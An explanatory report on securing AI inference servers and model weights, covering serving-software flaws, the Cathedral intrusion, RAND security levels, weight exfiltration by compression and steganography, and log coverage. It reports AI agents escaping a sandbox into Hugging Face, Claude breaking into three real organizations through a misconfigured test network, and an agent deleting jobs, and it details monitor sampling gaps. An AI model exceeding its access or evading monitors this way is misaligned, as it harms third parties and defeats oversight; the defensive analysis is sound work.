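Large inference services consist of several programs that send each other messages. Some packed these messages with *pickle*, a Python data format that can run code when a program opens it. Pickle is convenient between trusted programs, but it lets any stranger who can send the server a message take control of it. In *ShadowMQ*, Oligo Security describes finding this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Programmers had copied whole files between projects,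 and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

Meta and Modular fixed the flaw by switching to message formats that hold only data. NVIDIA, whose version of the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, made TensorRT-LLM check that each message came from a program holding a shared secret. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang had only partly fixed the flaw, and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve hadn't fixed it at all. Oligo took over two of the programs in its own tests and found thousands of these message connections open to the internet, but it did not report any attacks that used the flaw. In September 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) listed a critical case of the same class of mistake in another inference server, LightLLM.

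A real attack through inference software followed two months later at NEAR AI, which runs publicly available models for customers who want privacy. According to the company's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of its inference servers, and from there reached other parts of its infrastructure. The intruder downloaded the account details of about 100 users from a system behind Private Chat, a product that the company had deprecated but left running. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an old deployment, and logs exposed two customers' API keys.

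NEAR AI processes prompts inside *enclaves*, protected areas of the hardware that even the machine's operator can't look into. The intruder could still have read confidential requests on that server on November 8, because SGLang runs inside the enclave and the flaw let him run code there too. Remote attestation couldn't have prevented this, because it proves which software is running, and the server was running the genuine, flawed SGLang. The case supports Anthropic's idea of decrypting weights only inside a small loader program, since a small program has less code that could contain a flaw.

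Installing updates promptly might not have helped either. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) listed a critical SGLang flaw three weeks before the attack, but nobody has shown that the intruder used that flaw. NEAR AI reported the flaw in its case to the SGLang project after the attack, which suggests the flaw was new.

The leading AI developers publish little about the software on their servers, so it is hard to say how exposed they are to flaws like these. Oligo notes that SGLang's own list of adopters includes xAI and several large cloud companies. A developer's gateway would block anonymous requests and can also strip out any part of a request the service doesn't need, such as Triton's memory sharing. The remaining risk comes mostly from people who already have a valid key, as the contractors who reached Mythos Preview did.

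### Ports left open

A server usually listens on several ports. One accepts users' requests, while others let administrators load models or let the machines in a cluster share work. Programmers often leave authentication off these internal ports because they expect only their own machines to connect. If an operator exposes such a port to the internet, an outsider can bypass the gateway.

Two popular programs had serious flaws of this kind in late 2026. LMCache saves a model's intermediate calculations so that the server doesn't have to repeat them. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that anyone who could reach one of LMCache's components over a network could run code there, and that no fix existed yet. In November, the security company VulnCheck disclosed a flaw in llama.cpp, a program for running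 models on one's own machines, two days after its developers had released a fix. Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026) reported that the flaw was in an optional component that spreads a model's work over several computers, and that it scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

Even before a fix exists, an operator can keep strangers from exploiting either flaw by making the port accept connections only from the machines that need it. This takes almost no effort when engineers set the system up, but they can easily undo it later by opening a port to test something from home.

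### Sharing a machine with strangers

Cloud companies save money by running several customers' programs on one machine. They often put each program in a *container*, which gives the program its own view of the files and the network. Containers on the same machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. A *virtual machine* gives each customer a separate kernel, so it uses more resources than a container but is harder to break out of.

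AI chips make containers riskier because a container needs extra, highly privileged software to use the chips. Wiz has found two flaws in NVIDIA's software that let a program escape from its container. On a shared machine, a customer who escaped could read another customer's prompts or weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server* noted that a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit had become public only two weeks before the Triton flaws.

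To use such a flaw, an attacker must first run his own program on the machine, which someone who only sends prompts to a model normally can't do. He can do it on a hosting platform that accepts customers' models, because a model file in the pickle format can contain code. AI developers also run code for users when a model has a tool for executing the programs it writes. They confine this code to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that should have no route to anything valuable, but sandboxes can fail. According to the newsletter The Deep View, OpenAI's models escaped from one during an internal test in 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a model-hosting company.

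The safest arrangement is to give a restricted model its own machines and run no outsider's code on them. But the developer then pays for expensive chips that sit idle whenever demand for that model is low.

### The Cathedral case

In October 2026 it emerged that the startup Cathedral had broken into some of Anthropic's office systems. Cathedral develops AI-driven security tools for military use. Its founders are former DOGE employees, including Marko Elez, who had published an xAI key the year before. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarized a draft of Cathedral's findings and Anthropic's response, both of which The Washington Post had obtained.

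Cathedral was testing Anthropic's systems under a program that pays researchers to find flaws. Anthropic said the researchers spent several days trying to break into its own software and failed. They then targeted business software that Anthropic gets from other companies. Cathedral said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service.

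Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems. The data included business contacts at customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company "shut off their access the same day." The shutoff could have come on the day of the alert or the day of the report. If the alert came several days before the report, the agents could have had much longer to explore the systems than the statement suggests. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

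The two companies disagree about how Cathedral behaved and how much the break-in matters. Anthropic accused the startup of breaking the program's rules by failing to disclose everything it had done. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. An unnamed Trump administration official, however, told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind.

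Each company had something to gain from its version of events. Cathedral sells security to government agencies, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic was less than a month from listing its shares. But both companies agree that Cathedral got in through other companies' software.

Cathedral failed for several days against Anthropic's own software but succeeded in 12 hours against its suppliers' software, which suggests that the suppliers' software was easier to attack. That isn't surprising, because a large company uses many outside products and can't inspect or repair most of their code. The 12 hours could understate the work involved, because Cathedral may have learned something useful from the failed attempts.

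IANS Research's *Anthropic’s AI Models Hacked Three Organizations During Testing* (2026) argues that AI agents mostly speed up the exploitation of existing weaknesses. It therefore advises companies to remove exposed services, strengthen identity controls and secure their software supply chains before buying defences specific to AI.

The case is weaker evidence about the barrier between Anthropic's office systems and its model servers. If Cathedral did not reach the weights, the barrier may have stopped it, or it may never have tried to cross. A researcher can stop after proving a flaw is real, while a spy would use the same access to go further and might keep it for months. Nobody has published how long the agents were inside or whether they looked for a way from the office systems to the model servers.

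The kind of data they reached would help an attacker get further. Slack messages and meeting transcripts can contain the names of servers and unreleased models, and sometimes an access key that an engineer has pasted. A foreign intelligence service could use salaries and job offers to identify people it might recruit. The IT systems could matter most, since in many companies they manage employees' accounts and laptops, including those of the people who run the models. Anthropic hasn't said publicly which IT systems Cathedral reached.

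### Barriers between systems

Suppose an intruder takes over a recruiter's laptop at an AI company and wants to reach an inference server. *Segmentation* divides the company's network into zones and blocks all connections between them except those on a short list. Recruiting doesn't require access to the inference server, so the network blocks connections to it from the laptop. *Least privilege* gives every person and program only the permissions their work requires. If the intruder steals the recruiter's password, he can read job applications but can't change a server. Similarly, an inference server has permission to read the weights of the models it runs, but not the company's customer list.

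*Separate administrator accounts* limit what an intruder gains by hacking someone who controls the servers. An engineer uses one account for email and another for changing servers, preferably on a different laptop. If the engineer opens a malicious email attachment, the intruder gets the email account but not the control plane.

A vendor environment is harder to separate because it exists to let outsiders use the models. The developer can still restrict the connection to prompts and answers, which should limit an intruder to querying models. The April access to Mythos Preview is not known to have gone beyond that.

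These barriers are hard to maintain. Ten zones have 90 possible one-way connections between them, and someone has to remember why each exception exists. An engineer fixing an outage at night may open a connection and forget to close it. Companies also keep old systems running because a few users still depend on them, as NEAR AI did. The 18 agents stolen from it were on a legacy deployment outside the company's enclaves, so a protection it had built for newer systems didn't cover them.

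Logs can also undermine the separation between zones. Engineers collect them in one place to investigate faults, so a single system receives data from every zone. If a program writes an API key into its log, anyone who can read the log can use the key, even if they were never authorized to have it. NEAR AI revoked the two exposed keys after the attack, but developers can avoid the problem by having their software remove keys before writing to the log.

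Outside applications often have access to several zones because they are more useful with more data. The security company Trend Micro points out that a conventional sales tool might need only contact details, while an AI assistant typically also requests access to email histories, calendars and conversation logs. In 2025, thieves who compromised Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, stole customer data from companies including Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which all sell network security. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, told the Post in a comment on the Cathedral case that connecting outside applications to company systems was already a huge problem for everyone.

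AI assistants are likely to create more of these connections. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security company Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on the protocol, including some that could expose private networks. Many had not yet been fixed. Alt Security did not report breaking into Anthropic's own systems.

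Most companies also let employees use one login for everything. This helps security when someone leaves, because the company can close all of that person's access at once. But an attacker who takes over the login system can usually reset an administrator's password and sign in as that administrator, which can give access to both the office systems and the model servers. A developer can reduce this risk by running a separate login system for the model servers, but must then remove departing staff from both.

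Even when the networks are completely separated, an intruder can reach the inference servers through the ordinary laptops on which engineers write the servers' software. An intruder who controls such a laptop can add a few lines of malicious code, which the company's own deployment system then installs on the servers. To prevent this, a developer can require a second engineer to approve every change and have the servers reject any software without a valid signature from the build system. Reviewers in a hurry may approve changes they haven't read carefully, though, and engineers will want a way to skip the review when a service is down.

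## What would it take to steal the weights, and how well are they guarded?

To steal a model's weights, a thief has to reach a machine that holds them unencrypted, or find an encrypted copy and its key, and then get a very large file out, a step called *exfiltration*. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. A data-center connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry that in about 13 minutes, but such a transfer would stand out. A thief who can send 100 gigabytes a day unnoticed needs ten days, or two and a half if he first compresses the file to a quarter of its size.

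Sending out 100 gigabytes a day takes about 9 megabits a second, roughly the bandwidth of two high-definition video streams. That traffic might go unnoticed at a data center that serves images and video, but it would be conspicuous from a server that sends text to a few thousand people. A thief inside the building can avoid the network altogether, because a terabyte fits on a drive smaller than a matchbox.

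### Compressing a stolen copy

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, often to a half or a quarter of their original size. They rarely go much further, because the server has to calculate quickly with the compressed weights. A thief can compress the weights more, because he can accept a file that is slow to unpack and somewhat damaged, then repair it later on his own machines. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tested how much smaller the file can be made under these looser requirements.

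The method splits each layer's weights into short groups and builds a list of typical groups. For each real group, it stores only the number of the closest entry on the list. If a group has eight 16-bit weights, it takes 128 bits. With a list of 256 entries, each entry's number takes 8 bits, so the file shrinks to about a sixteenth of its original size. The method can repeat this on the differences between the real groups and their closest entries, which adds bits but improves accuracy. After the theft, the thief rebuilds an approximate model and trains it briefly to recover accuracy lost in compression.

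The researchers tried this on two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family. They measured the loss of quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Size reduction | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
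| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

Compressed to a fourteenth of its size (the paper says a sixteenth), the smaller model lost only 1.6 points after repair training on about 0.01% as much text as Alibaba had used to train it. With AQLM, a leading conventional method, the same model scored no better than chance at that size. The larger model lost 22 points, about half its lead over chance, when compressed to an eleventh of its size. It received only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller one, so a thief with more computing power could probably do better. At the mildest compression setting, the new method did no better than AQLM on the larger model.

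The paper's abstract describes compression of 16 to 100 times with minimal trade-offs, which goes beyond these results. The evidence for the higher figures comes from Llama-3-70B, whose weights stayed close to the originals even when compressed 160 times. The researchers lacked the resources to test whether that compressed model could still answer questions. Multiple-choice exam scores are also a poor guide to how well a compressed model would handle the long programming tasks that make a leading model worth stealing. A cautious developer should plan for a thief who can shrink a model about fifteenfold and treat hundredfold compression as possible but unproven.

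All of these ratios assume the original model uses 16 bits per weight. The trillion-weight model above uses only 8, so at 1.15 bits per weight it would shrink about sevenfold, to 144 gigabytes. At 100 gigabytes a day, copying it would take about a day and a half.

### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

If a developer blocks all outgoing traffic that doesn't look like an answer to a user, a thief can try to hide the weights in the answers, a technique called *steganography*. In the study's scenario, he has already taken over the model server and opened many accounts with the service. He encodes the weights in the wording of the answers sent to those accounts, so that "big" might mean 0 and "large" might mean 1. He then collects the answers and reassembles the file.

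The time this takes in days is

model size × compression ÷ (daily output per account × accounts × share of output that can carry hidden data).

The study assumes a model with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits, or 3.6 terabytes. It allows the thief up to 200,000 accounts, and up to a tenth of the output for hidden data. At those upper limits, the formula gives these times:

| What each account receives in a day | Size | Full copy | Copy compressed 32 times |
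|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 30 megabytes | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Compression also makes the thief more likely to finish before the developer detects him. The study assumes a 0.1% chance of detection each day. With text alone, his chance of getting a full copy over 6,000 days is about 0.25% (0.999^6000). With compression, the theft takes 188 days and his chance rises to about 83% (0.999^188).

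The shortest times are the least believable. The formula gives the thief the same daily risk whether he moves a megabyte or a terabyte, a limitation that the paper acknowledges. Compressing the weights 32-fold would also reduce quality more than the thief might accept, judging by the Qwen2 results. And 200,000 accounts is far more than Alibaba's distillation campaign used, which was just over 3,500 at its peak. At ten pages a day each, 3,500 accounts would take about 29 years to extract the compressed copy, though accounts that run coding tools all day receive far more text than that.

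### Limiting what leaves the servers

The study's scenario assumes that outgoing traffic is limited to roughly what users need. Without that limit, a thief who controls the servers could send the weights out much faster.

A limit on outgoing data protects a little-used model far better than a popular one. In the study's example, 100 million users each receive ten pages a day, for a total of 3 terabytes, nearly the size of the model. A limit that leaves room for all that text can't rule out theft by itself. If only 3,000 people use a restricted model, and each receives 3 megabytes of text a day, a hundred times as much, the limit can be as low as 9 gigabytes a day. Even after compressing the 3.6-terabyte file to a fourteenth of its size, a thief would need the whole allowance for a month, and customers would get no answers during that time. With only a tenth of the allowance, the theft would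 take more than nine months.

Images and voice require a higher limit, so the study suggests producing them on machines that don't hold the language model's weights. The developer also has to let the weights through when it sends a new version to another data center. Because that route is designed to carry terabytes, it is an obvious place to require a second person's approval.

A developer can also check the answers for hidden data by rerunning a sample of requests with the same weights. If the thief has changed the wording, the two versions won't match. Models normally pick their words partly at random, so the check has to reproduce the random choices, and small rounding differences between chips can cause false alarms. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether answers on its production service come from a particular set of weights. It now also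 cryptographically signs all of its internal token traffic, which has so far exposed one harmless glitch.

The compression study tested three defences that change the weights themselves. One trains the model to be harder to compress, which raised the thief's cost by only 3% to 10%. Another regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. The researchers found a mathematical way to undo much of the rearrangement, but rebuilding a whole model from the pieces was much harder than rebuilding one layer.

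The most promising method was a watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records which copy they came from and when. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip, and it survived further training. The researchers didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A developer can use a watermark to trace where a leak began, but only after getting hold of the stolen copy, and a government that keeps the weights for its own use won't release one.

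### RAND's attackers and security levels

Many thefts would need no hidden messages. RAND's 2024 report identifies 38 attack vectors, or ways of attacking model weights, in nine categories. Attackers can run their own code on the developer's machines, steal valid credentials, break the access control system, or bypass it by finding a less secure copy of the weights. They can exploit weaknesses specific to AI, including partial extraction of the weights through the model's outputs. They can get data from networks that seem out of reach, for example by picking up signals that electronic equipment gives off. They can also enter the building, compromise a supplier, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee.

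RAND then sorts attackers into five classes by their people, time and money, and defines a security level for each. A developer at a given level can probably stop that class of attacker and the weaker ones:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | What the level typically requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic measures such as software updates and limits on who can open the weights |
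| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Good industry practice throughout the company |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Few, closely monitored copies, access software that resists copying, and a program against insider theft |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Much stricter isolation, and protection of the weights even while the model is running |
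| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data, and purpose-built hardware |

The jump from SL3 to SL4 matters most in the debate over Chinese espionage. The agencies SL4 is meant to stop can combine hacking with human spies and physical break-ins, and their own governments can give them legal cover.

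The framework is based on informed judgment rather than measurement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies and six government specialists. It included most attack vectors because it had evidence that someone had used them successfully, but a few rest on testimony about secret operations. Most of the experts who rated the feasibility of attacks for each class of attacker commented on only a minority of the vectors, and they sometimes disagreed significantly.

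RAND also set the sizes of these operations before AI agents could do much hacking. In the Cathedral case, agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into outside software that Anthropic used. If a small group can now do work that once needed ten experienced people, defences that stopped criminal syndicates in 2024 may not stop them today.

### The main controls

Keeping fewer copies of the weights lowers the risk of theft. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is stolen is then about 18% with 20 copies and about 3% with three. A developer with customers around the world needs more than three copies, but it can delete those that nobody uses.

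If two people must approve any copying of the weights, one bribed engineer or one stolen account isn't enough to copy them. The rule is of little use if one administrator can switch it off. It also can't cover every use, because inference servers load the weights automatically. The program that loads them needs standing permission, and an attacker who takes over that program can bypass both approvers.

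RAND points out that most work with a model doesn't require flexible access to the full weights, so a developer can give employees software that runs, tests or trains the model but has no function for copying it. Reviewing one small program for flaws is easier than watching everything hundreds of researchers do. But researchers who study a model's internal workings need more direct access to the weights, and an intruder could use each exception made for them.

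Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights in the August 2026 Risk Report, according to rud.is. They include two-party approval and limits on outgoing bandwidth. Machines run only approved programs, and administrators of its cloud systems must log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session stays useful. The company also requires hardware security keys, accepts only authorized devices, and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations.

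The list doesn't show how well the controls work. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version, and readers can't tell which six. That is reasonable, since the caveats would help an attacker, but it means outsiders don't know, for example, whether the bandwidth limit covers every system that holds weights.

None of this stops an employee with legitimate access who decides to help a foreign government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times article on how companies guard against this. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to separate parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Meta employees outside the Superintelligence Lab can't enter its building, and even senior vice presidents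 need approval to visit.

In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that governments and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Background checks can catch a false name, but they can't show whether someone will threaten an engineer's parents abroad two years later. Monitoring may catch the theft that follows, but it makes honest employees feel distrusted.

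### Where the developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says the ratings came from two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters couldn't independently verify the report. The Israeli site ynet gives the same rating in its account of the report, *חשש בארה"ב* (2026).

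One named critic, Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their systems, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that China could beat defences at that level.

Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair criticism of a precise rating, because outside reviewers can miss controls that a company keeps secret and give it credit for controls that staff ignore in practice. The objection matters less for the claim that a capable state could steal the weights, because Anthropic has said much the same.

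Anthropic's August Risk Report says its protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It puts sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of software flaws out of scope, and says no leading developer has adequate protection against them. Anthropic has a motive to say that nobody does better, but it gains little by admitting the weakness in its own defences.

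The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether Anthropic fully reaches SL3. RAND's SL3 includes defence against insiders, so leaving out sophisticated insiders could partly explain a rating just below SL3.

That exclusion may also cover more people than it seems to. Anthropic runs its models on other companies' clouds, and some of those companies' employees may be able to access the machines that hold its weights. If Anthropic counts them as insiders, its stated protections don't cover theft by people it didn't hire, whose employers may compete with it.

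Anthropic first used these protections with Claude Opus 4, as it described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). "Level 3" is on Anthropic's own scale and doesn't imply that the company had reached RAND's SL3.

The newspaper's ratings covered only two companies. Google DeepMind and xAI have published security goals, which don't show what they have achieved. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security of about SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and about SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. In its August 2025 framework, xAI aimed to stop motivated non-state attackers. Meta's closed building shows that it takes spying seriously, but shows little about how it protects its servers.

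### Would better security slow research too much?

Rosen said developers would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models.

Researchers constantly download software, move data between systems and start experiments from home. On an isolated network, someone has to inspect each new program before it comes in, and a researcher whose experiment crashes at night may have to drive to the office to restart it. Security updates also arrive later.

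Anthropic said in May 2026 that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and was running real workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It hadn't focused on bringing physical security to the same standard. It has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the loss is closer to 5% or 50%.

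The companies' own warnings support the other side of the argument. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of how it could be misused, and a thief with the weights could ignore every restriction. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap says its AI systems could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI as soon as early 2027. It sets a target of July 1, 2027 for major hardening of the company's internal systems. On those dates, the models could arrive months before the defences, although Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time they arrive.

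A company might still hesitate because isolation slows development. Suppose isolation slows a developer by 10%, or about five weeks a year, and theft would wipe out a six-month lead over a rival. On speed alone, isolation is worth it only if it prevents a theft that had at least a 20% chance of happening that year. A company that puts the chance at 5% would rationally decline.

But this counts only the company's lead. If the thief uses the model to attack hospitals or power grids, other people suffer most of the harm, so the company has less reason to pay for security than the public has to want it. This is a good argument for making better security compulsory. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the labs "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it. A common rule would also keep careful American companies from falling behind careless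 ones, although foreign companies could still gain on both. Rosen wants the government to help by sharing specialist expertise and classified threat assessments.

Isolating the inference servers first would avoid much of the slowdown in research, because customers need only a narrow channel for prompts and answers, while researchers need far more freedom. Anthropic said in October that it planned to move inference systems into isolated environments in the near future. Isolating them will help only partly if the same weights stay on a research network, because a thief can steal them there instead. For the few most dangerous models, a developer could keep the finished weights off the ordinary research network and accept slower work.

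### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025. None appears to have become public since.

The leaks that RAND counted don't contradict this, because they came from people who had received the weights legitimately. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights online. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model. Both leaks became public because the leakers posted the weights for anyone to download.

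Spies and insiders have targeted other AI secrets. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. Those files were far smaller than a model's weights. Constantin also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room.

Security researchers also broke into leading developers' systems in 2026. Besides the Cathedral case, researchers used Claude to break into ChatGPT in a bug-hunting program, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Neither case is known to have involved the theft of weights, but both suggest that a skilled attacker can get at least part of the way to stealing them.

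A lack of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence that nobody has stolen a model's weights. A state that stole them would have good reason to run the model secretly on its own machines, and the developer might never notice.

The distillation campaigns of 2026 are better evidence that Chinese companies didn't have Claude's weights. Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to make Claude write out its reasoning. It would have had little reason to do this if it had the weights of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, because it could have produced the reasoning on its own servers. This doesn't rule out a theft by an intelligence agency that didn't share the weights with Chinese companies.

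Anthropic expects theft of its model weights to become more attractive as it closes off other ways to access its models' abilities, including distillation and accounts under false names. It also expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies.

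## How can a developer know that its own systems were untouched?

In April 2026 Anthropic said it had no evidence that the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview had affected its own systems. The value of such a statement depends on what the company recorded and how well it searched those records, because a company that kept no records could truthfully say the same.

A stronger claim is that any access would have appeared in the developer's records, and none did. To make this claim, the developer has to know what traces an intrusion would have left and that nobody removed them. The strongest claim is that access was impossible. A developer can make this claim without searching any records, because it depends on how the systems are built. For example, nobody can log in over the internet to a machine with no network connection.

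In an August security update, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worded its claims to reflect how thoroughly it had investigated each one (METR, 2026). After an investigation with outside consultants, it said it believed that attackers had accessed no sensitive information in two incidents. It had done only an initial scan for evidence that AI agents had hacked anyone during its tests, and it said it "currently" had none.

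A developer's claim that unauthorized access was impossible fails if the system differs from its design. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude was told that it had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, didn't know that a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Claude used the connection to break into three real organizations. A developer can test a claim of impossibility, for instance by trying to connect to its model servers from a vendor's network. But the test only covers the day it is run, so it would miss a connection that an engineer had opened the month before and since closed.

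### What the records need to cover

*Log coverage* is the share of relevant activity that a company records, keeps and can search. Relevant activity on a model server includes logins, software changes, programs opening the weight files, and data leaving each machine, including how much. A developer that logs only requests to the model can find out who queried it, but will learn little about an intruder who copied the files directly.

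An incident in Anthropic's August Risk Report shows that a company can miss activity on its own systems. According to rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. If an intruder had copied files instead, Anthropic would have had no reason to investigate.

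Companies also record activity that nobody examines. Anthropic's automated monitors read all of some kinds of internal traffic and small samples of others. According to rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened on traffic that the monitors sample at 0.2%. If a monitor picks requests at random at that rate, there is an 82% chance that it reads none of an intruder's 100 requests (0.998^100). Sampling is a sensible way to save computing power as long as the developer keeps the unread requests so that it can search them later.

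*Retention* determines how far back a search can go. Anthropic was able to find a January incident in August 2026 only because it had kept its test transcripts for seven months. Keeping customers' prompts that long would be harder to justify, since some customers choose Anthropic's services on the condition that it keeps nothing. The company is moving toward 30-day retention for its most capable models, because it has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests. A developer can keep records of logins and data volumes for years without storing anything a customer wrote.

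The records also have to be out of the intruder's reach. Someone who controls a server can usually edit or delete the logs stored on it. A common defence is to copy each entry immediately to a separate system, run by different administrators, that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The logging program can also add to each entry a short mathematical fingerprint of the one before it. An investigator can then detect a change to an old entry if somebody has stored a recent fingerprint elsewhere. Neither measure stops an intruder from adding false entries to the log. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined at OpenAI were spoofed.

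A search's findings also apply only to what the search covered. "Our own systems" might or might not include weights on a cloud partner's machines or office software run by another company. Redwood Research, which also investigated the attack on Hugging Face, analyzed data almost entirely from July 7 to 13, although OpenAI said the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after that. Redwood's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how far the compromise had spread. Redwood stated these limits plainly, but a reader who saw only a headline about an independent investigation might assume it covered the whole incident.

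Finally, someone has to be able to find the traces of unauthorized access. In March 2026, thieves used a stolen METR API key to run up large charges on public models. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that nobody noticed for weeks. Some users of METR's dashboard couldn't see the requests affected by rate limits, and staff who regularly tested unreleased models were used to strange errors. METR also wasn't paying for the tokens, so it received no bill that could have alerted staff.

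### How much a clean search proves

Suppose 1,000 developers each discover that outsiders have queried a restricted model, and that in 100 of these cases (10%) the outsiders also got into the servers behind it. The other 900 developers had no deeper intrusion. All 1,000 search their logs.

If 100 of 1,000 developers have had a deeper intrusion and log searches detect 80% of these intrusions, 80 developers find one and 20 miss it. The other 900 also find nothing, so a developer with a clean search has a 20 in 920 chance of a deeper intrusion, or about 2.2%. If log searches detect only 30%, 70 developers miss an intrusion, and the chance after a clean search is 70 in 970, or about 7.2%.

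In general, if *p* is the chance of an intrusion before the search and *d* is the share of intrusions the search would reveal, the chance after a clean search is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

| Chance before the search | Search reveals 30% | Search reveals 80% | Search reveals 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 1% |

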